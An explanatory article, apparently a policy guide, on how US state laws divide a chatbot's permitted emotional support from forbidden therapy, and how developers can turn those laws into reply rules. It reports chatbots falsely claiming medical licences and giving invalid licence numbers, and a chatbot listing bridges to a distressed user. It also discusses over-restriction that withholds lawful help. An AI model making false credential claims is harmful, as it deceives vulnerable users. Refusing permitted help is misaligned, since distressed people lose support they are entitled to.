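# Keeping a chatbot on the permitted side of a local legal line throughout a long conversation

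## The legal line between support and treatment, and how it differs by place

Several US states let a chatbot comfort a person in distress but reserve therapy for licensed people. An ordinary conversation can move from comfort to therapy without anybody planning it. Suppose a user in Chicago tells a general-purpose assistant that she has slept badly for a week, and it suggests less coffee and a fixed bedtime. By her sixth message she is writing about trouble at work. In the eleventh she mentions that mornings feel pointless and that she has stopped answering friends, and in the fifteenth she asks whether this sounds like depression. In the twentieth she asks the assistant to diagnose her and write an eight-week treatment plan. A reply that does both may break the law in Illinois, but many other states have no statute aimed at it.

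Drift is the gradual movement of a conversation, or of the model's behaviour in it, towards the forbidden side of a line. A crossing is a reply that does what the applicable law forbids, as the developer's written rules define it. The laws bind whoever provides the chatbot, so the user in Chicago is free to ask for anything, and only the assistant's replies can be crossings.

A developer can influence a chatbot's replies through a system prompt, safety training and classifiers. The chatbot runs on a language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. One user message and the model's reply make up a turn. For each reply, the model takes in the conversation so far, up to a maximum length called the context window. When a conversation outgrows the window, the developer has to drop or summarise the older part. The developer places the system prompt before the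 conversation. It holds instructions that the user normally does not see, such as "do not diagnose". In safety training, which happens before release, the developer adjusts the model with example conversations and graded replies. This makes good replies more likely but does not guarantee them. A classifier is a separate model that sorts messages or replies into categories, such as "asks for a diagnosis", and the developer can use the result to block or replace a reply. All three methods require someone to work out from the statutes which replies are forbidden.

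### Illinois: two prohibitions with different targets

Other states have borrowed heavily from the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since 1 August 2025. The act contains two prohibitions that summaries often conflate.

Section 20(a) binds companies with chatbots because it applies to everybody. No "individual, corporation, or entity" may provide, advertise or otherwise offer therapy or psychotherapy services to the public in Illinois, "including through the use of Internet-based artificial intelligence", unless a licensed professional conducts them. The Act defines these services as "services provided to diagnose, treat, or improve an individual's mental health or behavioral health". "Diagnose" and "treat" describe the request in the twentieth turn almost exactly. "Improve" is much broader and, taken literally, covers a running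 club. It also covers the tip about coffee in the first turn, since the assistant gave it to help her sleep and better sleep is good for mental health. The state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation, which enforces the Act, would have trouble defending so wide a reading, but the definition does not exclude it. The words "provided to" suggest that purpose matters, but it is unclear whether that means the developer's purpose in building a general assistant or the purpose evident from a single reply.

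Section 20(b) applies only to licensed professionals, such as psychologists, clinical social workers and marriage and family therapists. They may use AI for administrative work like scheduling and billing, and supplementary work like keeping therapy notes. They may not let it make independent therapeutic decisions, "detect emotions or mental states", interact directly with clients "in any form of therapeutic communication", or produce recommendations or treatment plans without a professional's review and approval.

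The Illinois Act defines therapeutic communication very broadly. It includes reflecting a client's thoughts back to them, giving behavioural feedback, and "offering emotional support, reassurance, or empathy in response to psychological or emotional distress". This definition does not by itself forbid a chatbot to tell an unhappy user that it is sorry to hear it. It covers only interaction "conducted in a clinical or professional setting", and the Act uses the term only in its rules about what licensed professionals may delegate, not in Section 20(a).

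A lawyer for the state could still argue that the list applies indirectly, but the argument would be weak. The Act's purpose clause names "unregulated artificial intelligence systems" among the providers from which it protects consumers, and a court might treat the list as a guide to what legislators thought therapy consists of. But the legislature wrote two separate definitions, tied one of them to a setting, and left that one out of the general ban. A developer that nevertheless adopted the empathy clause as its rule for ordinary users would be engaging in over-restriction, which means withholding help that the applicable law permits, and the users denied that help would be people in distress.

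Some published accounts overstate the reach of the Illinois law, and others understate it. Lopopolo (2026), in *U.S. states are all over the map*, describes the law as forbidding an AI system to hold a therapy conversation with a client or to read a client's emotions. Those limits come from section 20(b) and bind licensed professionals, a detail Lopopolo omits. Aldhalimi (2026), in *Governing AI for Mental Health*, treats Illinois as a clear example of a "clinical governance approach", which regulates clinicians' use of AI but leaves patients free to use an unregulated chatbot outside the clinic. This is right about section 20(b), but section 20(a) also covers a corporation that offers therapy through AI with no clinician involved, so consumer products are not automatically outside the law. Aldhalimi's point about differences among clinicians is stronger. The Act's definition of a licensed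 professional leaves out physicians, so a psychologist and a psychiatrist who see the same patient and use the same tool face different liability.

### The self-help exemption and the general-purpose chatbot

Section 35 exempts three things from the Act. A chatbot can't qualify for two of them, because religious counselling has to come from clergy or other religious leaders, and peer support has to come from "individuals with lived experience" of mental illness or of recovery from substance use. A developer would want to rely on the third, which covers educational resources and self-help materials that anyone can obtain, as long as they do not "purport to offer" therapy.

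A printed workbook on insomnia fits easily because everyone gets the same pages, anyone can buy it, and the cover doesn't promise treatment. A general-purpose chatbot is similar in some ways, since the public can use it and its developer sells it as an assistant for all sorts of tasks. In the first few turns of the Chicago conversation, it provides roughly what the workbook would. By the twentieth turn it is much less like the workbook, because its reply responds to one woman's work, friends and mornings, and nobody else will see it. The Act does not specify whether text written for a single reader counts as "materials" or "resources" available to the public.

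"Purport" raises a second difficulty. If it refers only to how the company presents its product, a developer can meet the requirement through careful marketing, whatever the model says in a conversation. If it also covers what the model writes, the developer could lose the exemption mid-conversation over a single sentence such as "as your therapist, I'd suggest". On Lopopolo's reading, the Act requires a licensed human wherever a product addresses distressed people and "calls itself therapy", which makes the label decisive. But the label cannot be the whole test, because section 20(a) forbids a company to provide therapy as well as to advertise it, and a company can provide therapy without advertising it. A developer that never calls its product therapy is therefore safe only if the exemption covers generated replies, or if "services provided to diagnose, treat, or improve" excludes a general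 assistant whose user happened to ask for such help.

Section 20(a) does not let users waive it. The Act's detailed consent rules concern recorded or transcribed sessions with a licensed professional. A disclaimer might help show that the product does not purport to be therapy, but a treatment plan would still be a treatment plan. After a hearing, the Department can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, based on the degree of harm and the circumstances. The Act does not define a single violation, so a long conversation could count as one violation, or each offending reply could count separately. The difference matters to a developer that serves thousands of people in Illinois.

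### Other states, other tests

Rhode Island adopted the Illinois structure almost word for word in June 2026, according to *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), an app company's survey that links each entry to the statute. Vermont passed its own version the same month. Both states prohibit offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides it, so a developer faces roughly the same questions in each as in Illinois. Colorado and Maine also passed laws in 2026, according to *State AI Therapy Laws in 2026* (The Professions Cloud, 2026), and *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists both among the states with a ban.

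Nevada's law, AB 406, came into force a month before the Illinois Act and draws the line differently. As Moen summarises it, an AI provider may not state or imply that its system is a doctor, psychiatrist, counsellor or therapist, or offer a system "specifically programmed" to deliver a service that would count as professional mental health care if a person provided it. The second prohibition depends on how the developer built the system. It seems plainly to cover an app whose system prompt instructs the model to conduct cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured treatment that works on habits of thought. If a general assistant starts the same exercises at turn twenty, its developer has a decent argument that nobody specifically programmed it to do so. But developers do train models on conversations with distressed users to make the replies safer, and an unsympathetic regulator could call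 that training specific programming. Nevada also keeps AI out of the mental health work of school counsellors, psychologists and social workers, and restricts clinicians' use of it in direct care.

Utah permits therapy-like chatbots, which Illinois forbids, and regulates them under HB 452. Lopopolo describes the law as covering chatbots built for the sort of private conversation that a person would have with a licensed counsellor and that a reasonable user would take for therapy. It does not cover scripted tools such as guided meditations. The supplier must disclose that the chatbot is AI before first use, again after a user has been away for seven days, and whenever a user asks. The supplier may not sell or share what users type, or use it to target advertising. A supplier that writes a detailed safety policy and files it with the state's Division of Consumer Protection can raise an affirmative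 defence against a charge of practising therapy without a licence. An affirmative defence, if proven, defeats a claim even where the alleged facts are true.

Aldhalimi objects that this arrangement makes the clinical safeguards voluntary. The filed policy must describe how licensed professionals helped develop the chatbot, but the law sets no minimum for their involvement, and a company that forgoes the defence need not describe it at all. Even so, Utah's law differs sharply from Illinois's for the user with bad sleep. A Utah product may answer her twentieth message with a plan, provided she knows she is talking to software. Aldhalimi notes that the same product would need changes to operate legally in Nevada.

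Tennessee's law covers only advertising. Since 1 July 2026, it has prohibited anyone from advertising or representing in the state that AI is, or can stand in for, a "qualified mental health professional". An assistant that makes no such claim can provide a treatment plan without violating this wording. An assistant that tells a user it can stand in for her therapist might violate it, if a court treats the assistant's statement as the company's representation. Tennessee is also the only one of the six states in Moen's main comparison where an injured person appears to have a right to sue, under the state's consumer protection act.

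New York and California regulate companion chatbots, which offer continuing, humanlike company. Their laws mainly require operators to take certain steps, and do not divide support from treatment. Operators must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, refer those users to crisis services, and tell all users that they are talking to an AI. New York requires this notice at the start of an interaction (at most once a day) and every three hours during long use. In the Chicago conversation, her remark in the eleventh turn that mornings feel pointless could be the first sign of suicidal thoughts, to which a companion chatbot in New York would have to respond. A developer whose chatbot refused all talk of mental health to avoid legal risk would still violate the law if the chatbot did not refer suicidal users to crisis services.

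Companion chatbot laws are spreading faster than therapy laws. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, found them in twelve states by September 2026. They are in force in New York, California and Hawaii and due to start in 2027 in the other nine, including Colorado and Rhode Island. These laws commonly prohibit misrepresenting a chatbot's output as a licensed professional's service, which bears directly on therapy. California and New York have since added protections for children. California's SB 1119, signed on 10 September 2026, requires independent child safety audits of companion chatbots and lets a child who suffers actual harm, or the child's parent or guardian, sue (WilmerHale, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*, 2026). New York enacted wider restrictions on companion chatbots' behaviour with children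 at the end of October (Associated Press, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026).

| State and law | In force | Main rule for a chatbot's provider | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada, AB 406 | 1 July 2025 | No claim to be a therapist or doctor; no system "specifically programmed" for mental health care | Up to $15,000 per violation |
| Illinois, Public Act 104-0054 | 1 August 2025 | No therapy services to the public unless a licensed professional conducts them | Up to $10,000 per violation |
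| Utah, HB 452 | 7 May 2025 | Disclosure, no sale of user data, no targeted advertising from user input | Up to $2,500 per violation |
| New York, companion law | 5 November 2025 | Crisis protocol and repeated notice that the user is talking to AI | Up to $15,000 per day |
| California, SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Crisis protocol and notice that the user is talking to AI | Private suit for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
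| Rhode Island, P.L. 2026 ch. 374 | 22 June 2026 | As in Illinois | No dollar amount |
| Tennessee, Public Chapter 647 | 1 July 2026 | No advertising of AI as a qualified mental health professional | $5,000 per violation |

### Why the counts of "bans" disagree

Sources disagree on how many states ban AI therapy. In July 2026, Lopopolo counted six states that had moved against chatbots offering something close to mental health care: Illinois, Nevada, Utah, New York, Texas and Pennsylvania. Only Illinois and Nevada had what Lopopolo calls a ban, and Texas and Pennsylvania had passed no AI law on the subject. Moen also counted six states in October, but they were Illinois, Nevada, Utah, Tennessee, Rhode Island and Vermont. Moen included only laws aimed specifically at AI therapy or mental health chatbots, whether or not they ban anything, and only if the text was available on a legislature's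 own site or in the official session laws. By Moen's count, four of the six states prohibit AI therapy without a licensed professional. Nevada is one of the four, although Moen's fuller description of its law is about claims and specific programming.

In November, Ruder counted seven states: Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada. Omitting Utah makes sense for a list of bans, but the list includes Tennessee, whose law restricts what a company may say about its product and doesn't regulate the conversation. Together, all these lists name eight states with a law directed at AI in mental health care. Without Utah and Tennessee there are six, though Nevada's inclusion is doubtful. The total is of little use to someone writing rules for a model, because the rules must specify whether a given state prohibits the treatment plan, prohibits the claim to be a therapist,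 or only requires a disclosure.

The list will also change. State legislators introduced nearly 100 chatbot-specific bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). When Aldhalimi wrote, New York had a pending bill similar to Illinois's, with penalties of up to $50,000 per violation. No federal statute covers AI therapy, but an executive order of December 2025 set up a Department of Justice task force to challenge state AI laws that impede federal priorities. Aldhalimi expects that the safety requirements in Utah, New York and Nevada could be targets.

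### California's vetoed bill

California nearly joined the states with a therapy law. SB 903 passed the Assembly 74 to 1 and the Senate 40 to 0 (LegiScan, *CA SB903*, 2026), but Governor Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026. Shortly before the veto, Ibarra (2026) reported in *As AI 'Therapists' Dish Out Advice* that Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote the bill, wanted to allow AI for administration and for supporting clinicians but not for practising psychotherapy.

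GovBuddy's *SB 903* (2026) reproduces the final text of the bill, which is not law. The bill adopted the title and framework of the Illinois Act but clarified several of its vague provisions. It defined psychotherapy services as services "to diagnose or treat" a mental health or substance use disorder, dropping the troublesome word "improve". It also removed empathy and reassurance from the list of therapeutic communications, and it expressly excluded general wellness education and guidance that promotes overall health and does not aim to diagnose or treat a specific disorder or concern. Under those definitions, the advice about coffee is clearly permitted and the eight-week plan for depression looks like treatment, although the bill, like the Illinois Act, tied therapeutic communication to a clinical or professional setting.

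For consumer chatbots, the bill mainly restricted claims. It would have barred anyone from advertising or purporting to offer psychotherapy through a companion chatbot, including by calling the chatbot a therapist. Its other restrictions applied where AI assisted in psychotherapy services or in screening people for them. In those settings, AI could not make therapeutic decisions, detect emotions or perform screening unless a licensed professional reviewed and approved the result. AI could converse therapeutically with patients without that approval only if the Food and Drug Administration had cleared the tool for that use and the tool met federal health privacy rules. Illinois makes no such exception. The bill expressly allowed AI to recommend that a person with serious concerns talk to a licensed professional. It also allowed AI to administer a standard questionnaire, add up the score and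 send it to a clinician, so long as the AI did not use the score to advise the person or to judge how urgent the need was.

Newsom objected to the breadth of the restrictions, including the requirement that a professional directly approve routine screening decisions, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026). He invited further work on preserving professional judgment without the full set of requirements. Neither point concerns the distinction between wellness guidance and treatment, so a later bill could well reuse those definitions. The legislature could override the veto with two thirds of each house, and the original votes were far above that, but overrides are rare. On the same day, Newsom signed AB 1979, which bars AI from independently performing functions that the law reserves for licensees and brings health care chatbots under the state's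 medical confidentiality law. The bill mainly concerns clinical judgment in health facilities, but if regulators apply the bar on reserved functions more widely, California may restrict AI therapy more than the veto suggests.

### Pennsylvania and the older licensing laws

A state can also act without an AI statute. On 1 May 2026 Pennsylvania sued the company behind Character.AI, a site where users create characters and chat with them. It sued under the Medical Practice Act, which forbids anyone without a licence from practising medicine or attempting to offer to do so. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes how an investigator in Harrisburg searched the site for "psychiatry" and picked a character named Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." Users had interacted with Emilie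 about 45,500 times by mid-April.

The investigator wrote that he felt sad, empty, tired and unmotivated. Emilie mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked whether she could assess if medication might help, the character replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". It then claimed to have a medical degree from London and a British registration. When he asked about Pennsylvania, it claimed to be licensed there too and gave a licence number that the state says is invalid. The state argues that the company practises medicine unlawfully by letting a character hold itself out as a licensed doctor. It is seeking an injunction, and under the Medical Practice Act it does not have to show that anyone was harmed.

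This is an easier case than the one in Chicago, because Emilie was described as a psychiatrist before the first message and a general assistant is not. Even so, the state relies heavily on the false licence number, which appeared only because the user kept asking and could have appeared without the company or the character's creator writing it. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) reports that medical characters on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI all produced a false Pennsylvania licence number when a reporter prompted them.

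The court has not yet had to decide whether a company "practises" medicine through what its character says. As of 30 July 2026, the latest step Lopopolo reports is a postponement that gave Character.AI until 1 September to respond. If Pennsylvania wins, other states could bring the same claim, since nearly all of them have a medical licensing law. Texas has already opened an investigation of Meta and Character.AI under its general consumer protection law, over claims that they market their chatbots as mental health tools. A developer therefore cannot assume that states without an AI therapy statute set no limits. At the least, a model that claims to hold a licence is a legal risk everywhere.

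### Lines of the same kind outside mental health

Regulators have drawn comparable lines in other fields. In the United Kingdom, anyone may explain how a pension or an index fund works, but advising a person on the merits of buying or selling a particular investment is a regulated activity under the Regulated Activities Order of 2001. For most firms that already hold a licence from the Financial Conduct Authority, the regulated part is the "personal recommendation", which the firm presents as suitable for the customer or bases on the customer's circumstances. Under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, by contrast, software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis or treatment. The manufacturer states this "intended purpose" in the label, instructions, promotional material and clinical evaluation. The regulation does not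 treat general-purpose software as a medical device, even when people use it in health care, nor software for lifestyle and well-being. A long conversation is much more likely to change the result under the British test than under the European one. After a user has spent fifteen turns discussing her debts, age and retirement plans, almost any suggestion a chatbot makes about a particular fund will draw on her circumstances. The manufacturer's stated purpose does not change during the conversation, unless a regulator decides that the model's replies are part of the statement.

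## Turning a law into rules a model can follow

An operational policy is a set of written rules, with examples, that translate a law into decisions about individual replies. If a developer instead pasted the Illinois Act into the system prompt, the model would have to work out in every conversation what it means to "improve" someone's mental health, and its answer might vary. When the Act passed, Mario Treto Jr., who heads the department that enforces it, declined to discuss specific examples and said he would look at "the letter of the law", according to the Daily Herald's *Illinois bans AI therapy as some states begin to scrutinize chatbots*. The developer therefore has to make these decisions and be ready to defend them.

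### What the product settles before the first message

Some of the legal risk comes from the product's name, advertising and purpose, and rules about replies cannot remove it. *Illinois enacts first in the nation guardrails on AI therapy*, a note from the law firm Baker Botts, advises developers not to market a product as "therapy" unless they intend it only for use under a licensed professional's supervision. Nevada's law applies to the provider's own statements as well as the model's. The developer should settle these matters with lawyers and record the decisions at the top of the policy, because rules written for a general assistant would be wrong for an app called Pocket Therapist.

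A chatbot's replies can change its legal category. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025) defines a mental health chatbot partly by whether "a reasonable person would believe" that it can provide therapy or help manage a mental health condition. People form such beliefs from conversations as well as from advertisements. The New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025) defines an AI companion as a system designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier sessions to personalise later ones, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. A system must do all three to meet the definition. A developer can switch memory off, while unprompted questions are part of the model's behaviour, so a rule against opening with "how has your mood been since Tuesday?"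 could help to keep a general assistant outside the companion law.

A legal category can also carry duties that apply before the reply that places a chatbot in it. Utah requires a mental health chatbot to disclose that it is an AI before first use, so if a product's replies in the fourth turn make it a mental health chatbot, a disclosure made then is already late. The simplest solution is to tell every user in every state, before the first message, that the chatbot is an AI.

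### Nine acts under four laws

A reply can contain several acts, and the policy has to classify each one. The hardest distinction is between a standard exercise, such as breathing out slowly for a count of six, and a tailored technique, which the assistant builds from what the user has told it.

The markings below assume a general-purpose assistant for adults that remembers past sessions, makes no claims about mental health in its advertising and involves no clinicians. Only the three entries marked "expressly" come directly from a statute's text. The rest are interpretations, not settled law. The "forbidden" marking for Illinois is also an interpretation, since a court might hold that a general assistant does not provide a "service" when it answers a question.

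| Act | Illinois | Nevada | Utah | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listening and sympathy | Allowed: the empathy clause covers clinical settings only | Allowed: no claim and no disorder | Allowed: no limit in the chatbot law | Allowed: no limit in the companion law |
| General information | Allowed: an educational resource | Allowed: no claim and no disorder | Allowed: as above | Allowed: as above |
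| Standard self-help exercise | Allowed: close to a published workbook | Allowed: close to the self-help exception | Allowed: as above | Allowed: as above |
| Technique tailored to this user | Uncertain: may "improve" mental health, and has one reader | Allowed, unless it addresses a disorder | Allowed, but may make the product a mental health chatbot | Allowed: as above |
| Named diagnosis | Forbidden: "diagnose" | Uncertain: may imply that the system can provide care | Allowed with disclosure; a filed policy gives a defence to a licensing charge | Uncertain: licensing law may apply |
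| Treatment plan | Forbidden: "treat" | Uncertain: as for a diagnosis | As for a diagnosis | Uncertain: as for a diagnosis |
| Claim to be a therapist | Forbidden: offers therapy | Forbidden expressly, if the provider knowingly causes it | Uncertain: licensing law may apply | Uncertain: licensing law may apply |
| Promise of continuing care | Uncertain: may "offer" a service | Uncertain: may imply that users can obtain care | Allowed, but may make the product a mental health chatbot | Allowed, but may make the product a companion |
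| Referral | Allowed: neither diagnosis nor treatment | Allowed: provides no care itself | Allowed expressly | Required expressly of companions after signs of suicidal thoughts; otherwise allowed |

Nevada is more lenient than Illinois on tailored techniques because its definitions differ. The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) ties professional care to the diagnosis, treatment or prevention of "mental illnesses or emotional or behavioral disorders". Advice about nerves before a speech involves no disorder, although a strict regulator could stretch "prevention" to cover it. The classification can change during a conversation. Once the assistant has told a user that he has an anxiety disorder, the same advice starts to look like treatment.

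Writing the policy can itself create legal risk in Nevada. If a developer lists treatment plans as allowed there and trains the model on that rule, its defence that nobody "specifically programmed" the assistant to write them is much weaker. Similarly, the ban on claims applies where a provider "knowingly" causes or programs the system to make them. The ban may not cover a false claim the developer didn't expect, but a developer whose own tests repeatedly produce the same claim would struggle to deny knowing about it.

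In Utah, a good operational policy could also help a supplier use the affirmative defence to a charge of unlicensed practice. The defence requires the supplier to have created, maintained and implemented a policy, according to the text in Counsel Stack's *Utah § 58-60-118*. The policy must describe the clinicians' part in development and how the supplier regularly tests the chatbot, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check*.

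A model cannot act on an entry marked "uncertain", so the developer has to choose a default for each one and record who chose it. In Nevada, the safer default for diagnoses and plans is to decline. For tailored techniques in Illinois, the assistant can take a middle course by offering a standard exercise and leaving the user to adapt it. This gives the user most of the help and keeps the reply close to what a workbook would contain.

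### One conversation, four laws

Suppose a man tells the assistant about his Monday meetings. The replies below are what a model might write without an operational policy. Only the man's location changes between them. A law is "engaged" once the developer has something to decide or do because of it, which may be well before anyone breaks it.

| Turn | What happens | Act | Law first engaged |
|---|---|---|---|
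| 1 | He dreads the meetings; the assistant sympathises and asks what happens in them | Listening | None |
| 2 | He asks why his heart races; it explains how the body reacts to a threat | General information | None |
| 3 | He wants something to do beforehand; it describes a breathing exercise | Standard exercise | None |
| 4 | He says his manager mocked him in March; it ranks the situations he fears and suggests starting with one question in a small meeting | Tailored technique | Illinois, Utah |
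| 5 | He writes that people might be better off without him; it asks directly about suicide and gives him the 988 crisis line | Referral | New York |
| 6 | He says he is safe and asks what is wrong with him; it tells him he has social anxiety disorder | Named diagnosis | Nevada |
| 7 | He asks how to get over it; it writes an eight-week programme with weekly targets | Treatment plan | No new law |
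| 8 | He asks whether he should see somebody; it offers to be his therapist and check on him every Sunday | Claim and promise | No new law |

Under this policy, the assistant first crosses the line in Illinois at turn 6, two turns after the law begins to apply. In Nevada, it is uncertain whether the diagnosis at turn 6 crosses the line, and the first clear crossing is the claim at turn 8. Utah's law begins to apply at turn 4, because by then a reasonable person might believe the assistant can help him manage a mental health condition. New York's law applies only if the product is a companion.

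The referral at turn 5 is the only reply in the second half that all four states clearly allow. If the developer had ended the conversation at turn 4 to be safe in Illinois, the chatbot might never have received the message that called for the referral.

### When the acts add up

Rules about single replies can miss treatment that builds up slowly. A woman in Springfield, Illinois, might ask for help with low mood over eight consecutive evenings, one turn each evening. On the first evening the assistant suggests she rate her mood out of ten. On the second it offers a standard exercise, writing down a gloomy thought and the evidence against it, and on the third it asks how that went. By the fifth it has pointed out that her ratings fall on Sundays and suggested doing the exercise on Sunday afternoons. On the eighth it tells her that her ratings have risen and proposes a harder exercise.

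Over the eight evenings, the assistant has assessed her, given her an exercise, measured the result and adjusted the exercise, which is roughly what a course of therapy involves. It has named no condition and written no plan, and most of these replies would pass on their own as listening, information or self-help. The Illinois ban covers "services", a word that describes a series of replies at least as naturally as a single one. The Act's list of therapeutic communications includes helping clients to "develop or modify therapeutic goals", though that list does not bind a consumer product.

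Catching this takes a session-level check of the conversation so far, not just the latest turn. The check could record whether the assistant has repeatedly collected symptoms or ratings, set an exercise, followed it up, and changed it because of the results. Once all four are present, the Illinois rules would treat the next adjustment as part of a treatment plan. That threshold is a judgement, and clinicians should test it against real cases. The check should not flag a user who only returns and asks for another exercise. If the assistant had no memory between evenings, it could not build up the series unless she supplied the history herself.

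### One rule everywhere, or one for each place

The strictest design applies the tightest marking in each row to every user. With these four states, no user anywhere would get a tailored technique, a diagnosis, a treatment plan or a promise of continuing care. The design is easy to maintain, and it works even when the developer doesn't know where a user is. It does not remove all legal risk, because a refusal does not satisfy New York's crisis duty.

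Its main drawback is over-restriction. The man with the Monday meetings would lose the suggestion in turn 4 in Nevada, Utah and New York, whose chatbot laws do not clearly forbid it. Reason Foundation's *Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* argues that Nevada's law could already deny residents "safe and effective treatment", though chatbots in general are hard to call safe. The Daily Herald describes a study in which several chatbots simply listed bridges when a user said he had just lost his job and asked about tall ones. But a strict rule also removes harmless help, and a user who gets nothing may go to a less careful product. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told the Daily Herald that she saw no way to stop people using chatbots for emotional support.

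Separate rules for each place let the chatbot give more help but need much more upkeep. Moen counted eighteen laws on AI therapy and companion chatbots in sixteen states by October 2026. Marking nine acts for each of sixteen states takes 144 markings, which the developer has to recheck as legislatures change the law. More rules also give the model more chances to apply the wrong one. Some companies leave a state instead. The therapy app Ash blocked users in Illinois until the requirements became clearer, according to Particle.news' *Illinois Launches Complaint-Based Enforcement of AI Therapy Ban*. This removed the legal risk of serving them, but it also removed all the help they got from the app.

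A common core with local additions is the better choice for most developers. Listening, general information, standard exercises and referrals are allowed in all four states, so the core can allow them everywhere. It can forbid the chatbot from claiming to be a therapist everywhere, because users lose nothing useful. It can also include the AI disclosure and the crisis referral, which add little burden where no law requires them. That leaves four acts that need local rules, or 64 markings across sixteen states instead of 144. A small company could reasonably go further and decline diagnoses and treatment plans everywhere, because the rules on both are uncertain in Nevada and New York. It would then need local rules only for tailored techniques and continuing care.

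### Detecting suicidal thoughts in New York and emotions in Illinois

New York and Illinois law seem to conflict over the crisis referral in the core. The New York State Senate's *Section 1701 Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) requires an AI companion to have a protocol that makes "reasonable efforts for detecting and addressing suicidal ideation". Illinois forbids letting AI "detect emotions or mental states".

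For an ordinary consumer chatbot there is no conflict, because the Illinois clause binds only licensed professionals. Some summaries describe the Act more broadly. IDFPR's *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), the enforcing department's press release, says the Act prohibits "anyone" from using AI for therapeutic decision-making, but the clause on therapeutic decisions also binds only professionals. Orrick's *Illinois Enacts Law Regulating AI with Sweeping Implications for Behavioral Health Delivery* (2025), a law firm's client alert, says at one point that the Act appears to bar chatbots from "directly interacting with end users". Its closing advice limits the ban to therapeutic communication in a clinical or professional setting, which fits the text better. A developer that switched off suicide detection in Illinois because of the broader reading would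 endanger users to comply with a rule that does not apply to it.

The conflict affects services that licensed professionals run. Suppose a group of psychologists offers the same between-session companion to clients in Chicago and New York. In New York the companion must look for suicidal remarks, but in Illinois a filter that does so may be detecting a mental state. In the blog post *An Illinois AI therapy ban*, the researcher levon003 similarly suggests that ordinary moderation filters that infer a user's intent might be illegal in online communities run by mental health professionals. It would be a weak defence to say that the psychologists' filter detects what a client wrote, not what the client feels, because its purpose is to infer risk from the words. The clause would not bind psychiatrists, since the Act leaves out physicians, but it does bind advanced practice psychiatric nurses,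 as Travis Gilly observes in an article summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Gilly on Consent to Clinical Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Illinois may resolve much of this itself. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0316*, which had passed the Senate and reached the House by June 2026, would require companion chatbots to detect suicidal remarks, starting on 1 January 2027. It would also exempt a chatbot from the therapy Act if it complies with the new rules and "does not provide therapy or psychotherapy services". The exemption would add little for consumer chatbots, since the therapy Act mainly forbids providing or offering therapy. It would be more useful to the psychologists, who could argue that a companion which only listens and refers is outside the Act. Until such a law is in force, the psychologists need legal advice before using the filter in Illinois. Consumer developers should keep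 detection on everywhere and use the result only to offer crisis help.

### Whether lawyers and clinicians label replies alike

A rule is of no use if experts apply it differently. To test whether they agree, a developer can collect perhaps 200 borderline replies, each with a named state and the conversation that led to it. At least two lawyers and two clinicians then independently label each reply as allowed, forbidden or uncertain.

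The share of identical labels is a poor measure, because people who label most replies "allowed" will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose, for simplicity, that two lawyers use only two labels, "forbidden" and "allowed". One marks 60 of the 200 replies as forbidden and the other marks 50, including 40 that both mark. They also agree that 130 replies are allowed, so they agree on 170 of 200, or 0.85. By chance, both would choose "forbidden" in 0.30 × 0.25 of cases and "allowed" in 0.70 × 0.75, which adds up to 0.60. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.60) ÷ (1 − 0.60), or about 0.63, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Krippendorff's alpha serves the same purpose for larger groups or when some people skipped some replies.

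One overall figure can hide the cause of disagreement, so the developer should calculate kappa for each act, both within each profession and between the two. If the members of each profession agree with one another but the two professions disagree, they are probably answering different questions. A clinician may classify the ranking of feared situations in turn 4 as treatment because therapists use it, while a lawyer may consider it allowed because no one has mentioned a disorder. It would be better for clinicians to decide which act a reply performs and for lawyers to decide how each state's law treats that act.

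If the lawyers still disagree with each other, clearer examples may help. If the disagreement persists, the statute is probably vague on that point, and the case is best labelled "uncertain". A majority vote would hide the disagreement, and the developer would then train and test the model on labels that nearly half its experts could reject.

### Why each rule needs a date and a version

The correct marking can change within days. Moen last verified the citations in his survey on 25 October 2026, and three days later the Associated Press reported New York's new restrictions on chatbots' behaviour with children. Pending bills could also change the New York column. An early version of one, LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025), was still in the Senate Rules Committee in June 2026. It would make chatbot owners liable for any "substantive response, information, or advice" that would be unlicensed practice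 if a person gave it, which could change the marking for diagnoses and treatment plans from uncertain to forbidden. A critic argues in Bloomberg Government's *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* that courts would have to guess where information ends and practice begins. A narrower bill from August, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), targets the impersonation of licensed professionals, so its clearest effect would be on claims to be a therapist. It would not let an operator escape liability by telling users that they are talking to a chatbot.

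Dates also matter when someone complains. Illinois investigates complaints, which may arrive months after the conversation, and the developer will want to show which rule the model was following that day. Test results have the same problem. If crossings fall by half after the developer has loosened the definition of a treatment plan, the model may not have improved at all. Every label and test score should therefore record the version of the rule behind it. One entry in the policy might look like this:

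- Rule IL-5, named diagnosis, version 3. Applies to replies sent from 1 December 2026. Next review: 1 January 2027, the planned start of SB 316.
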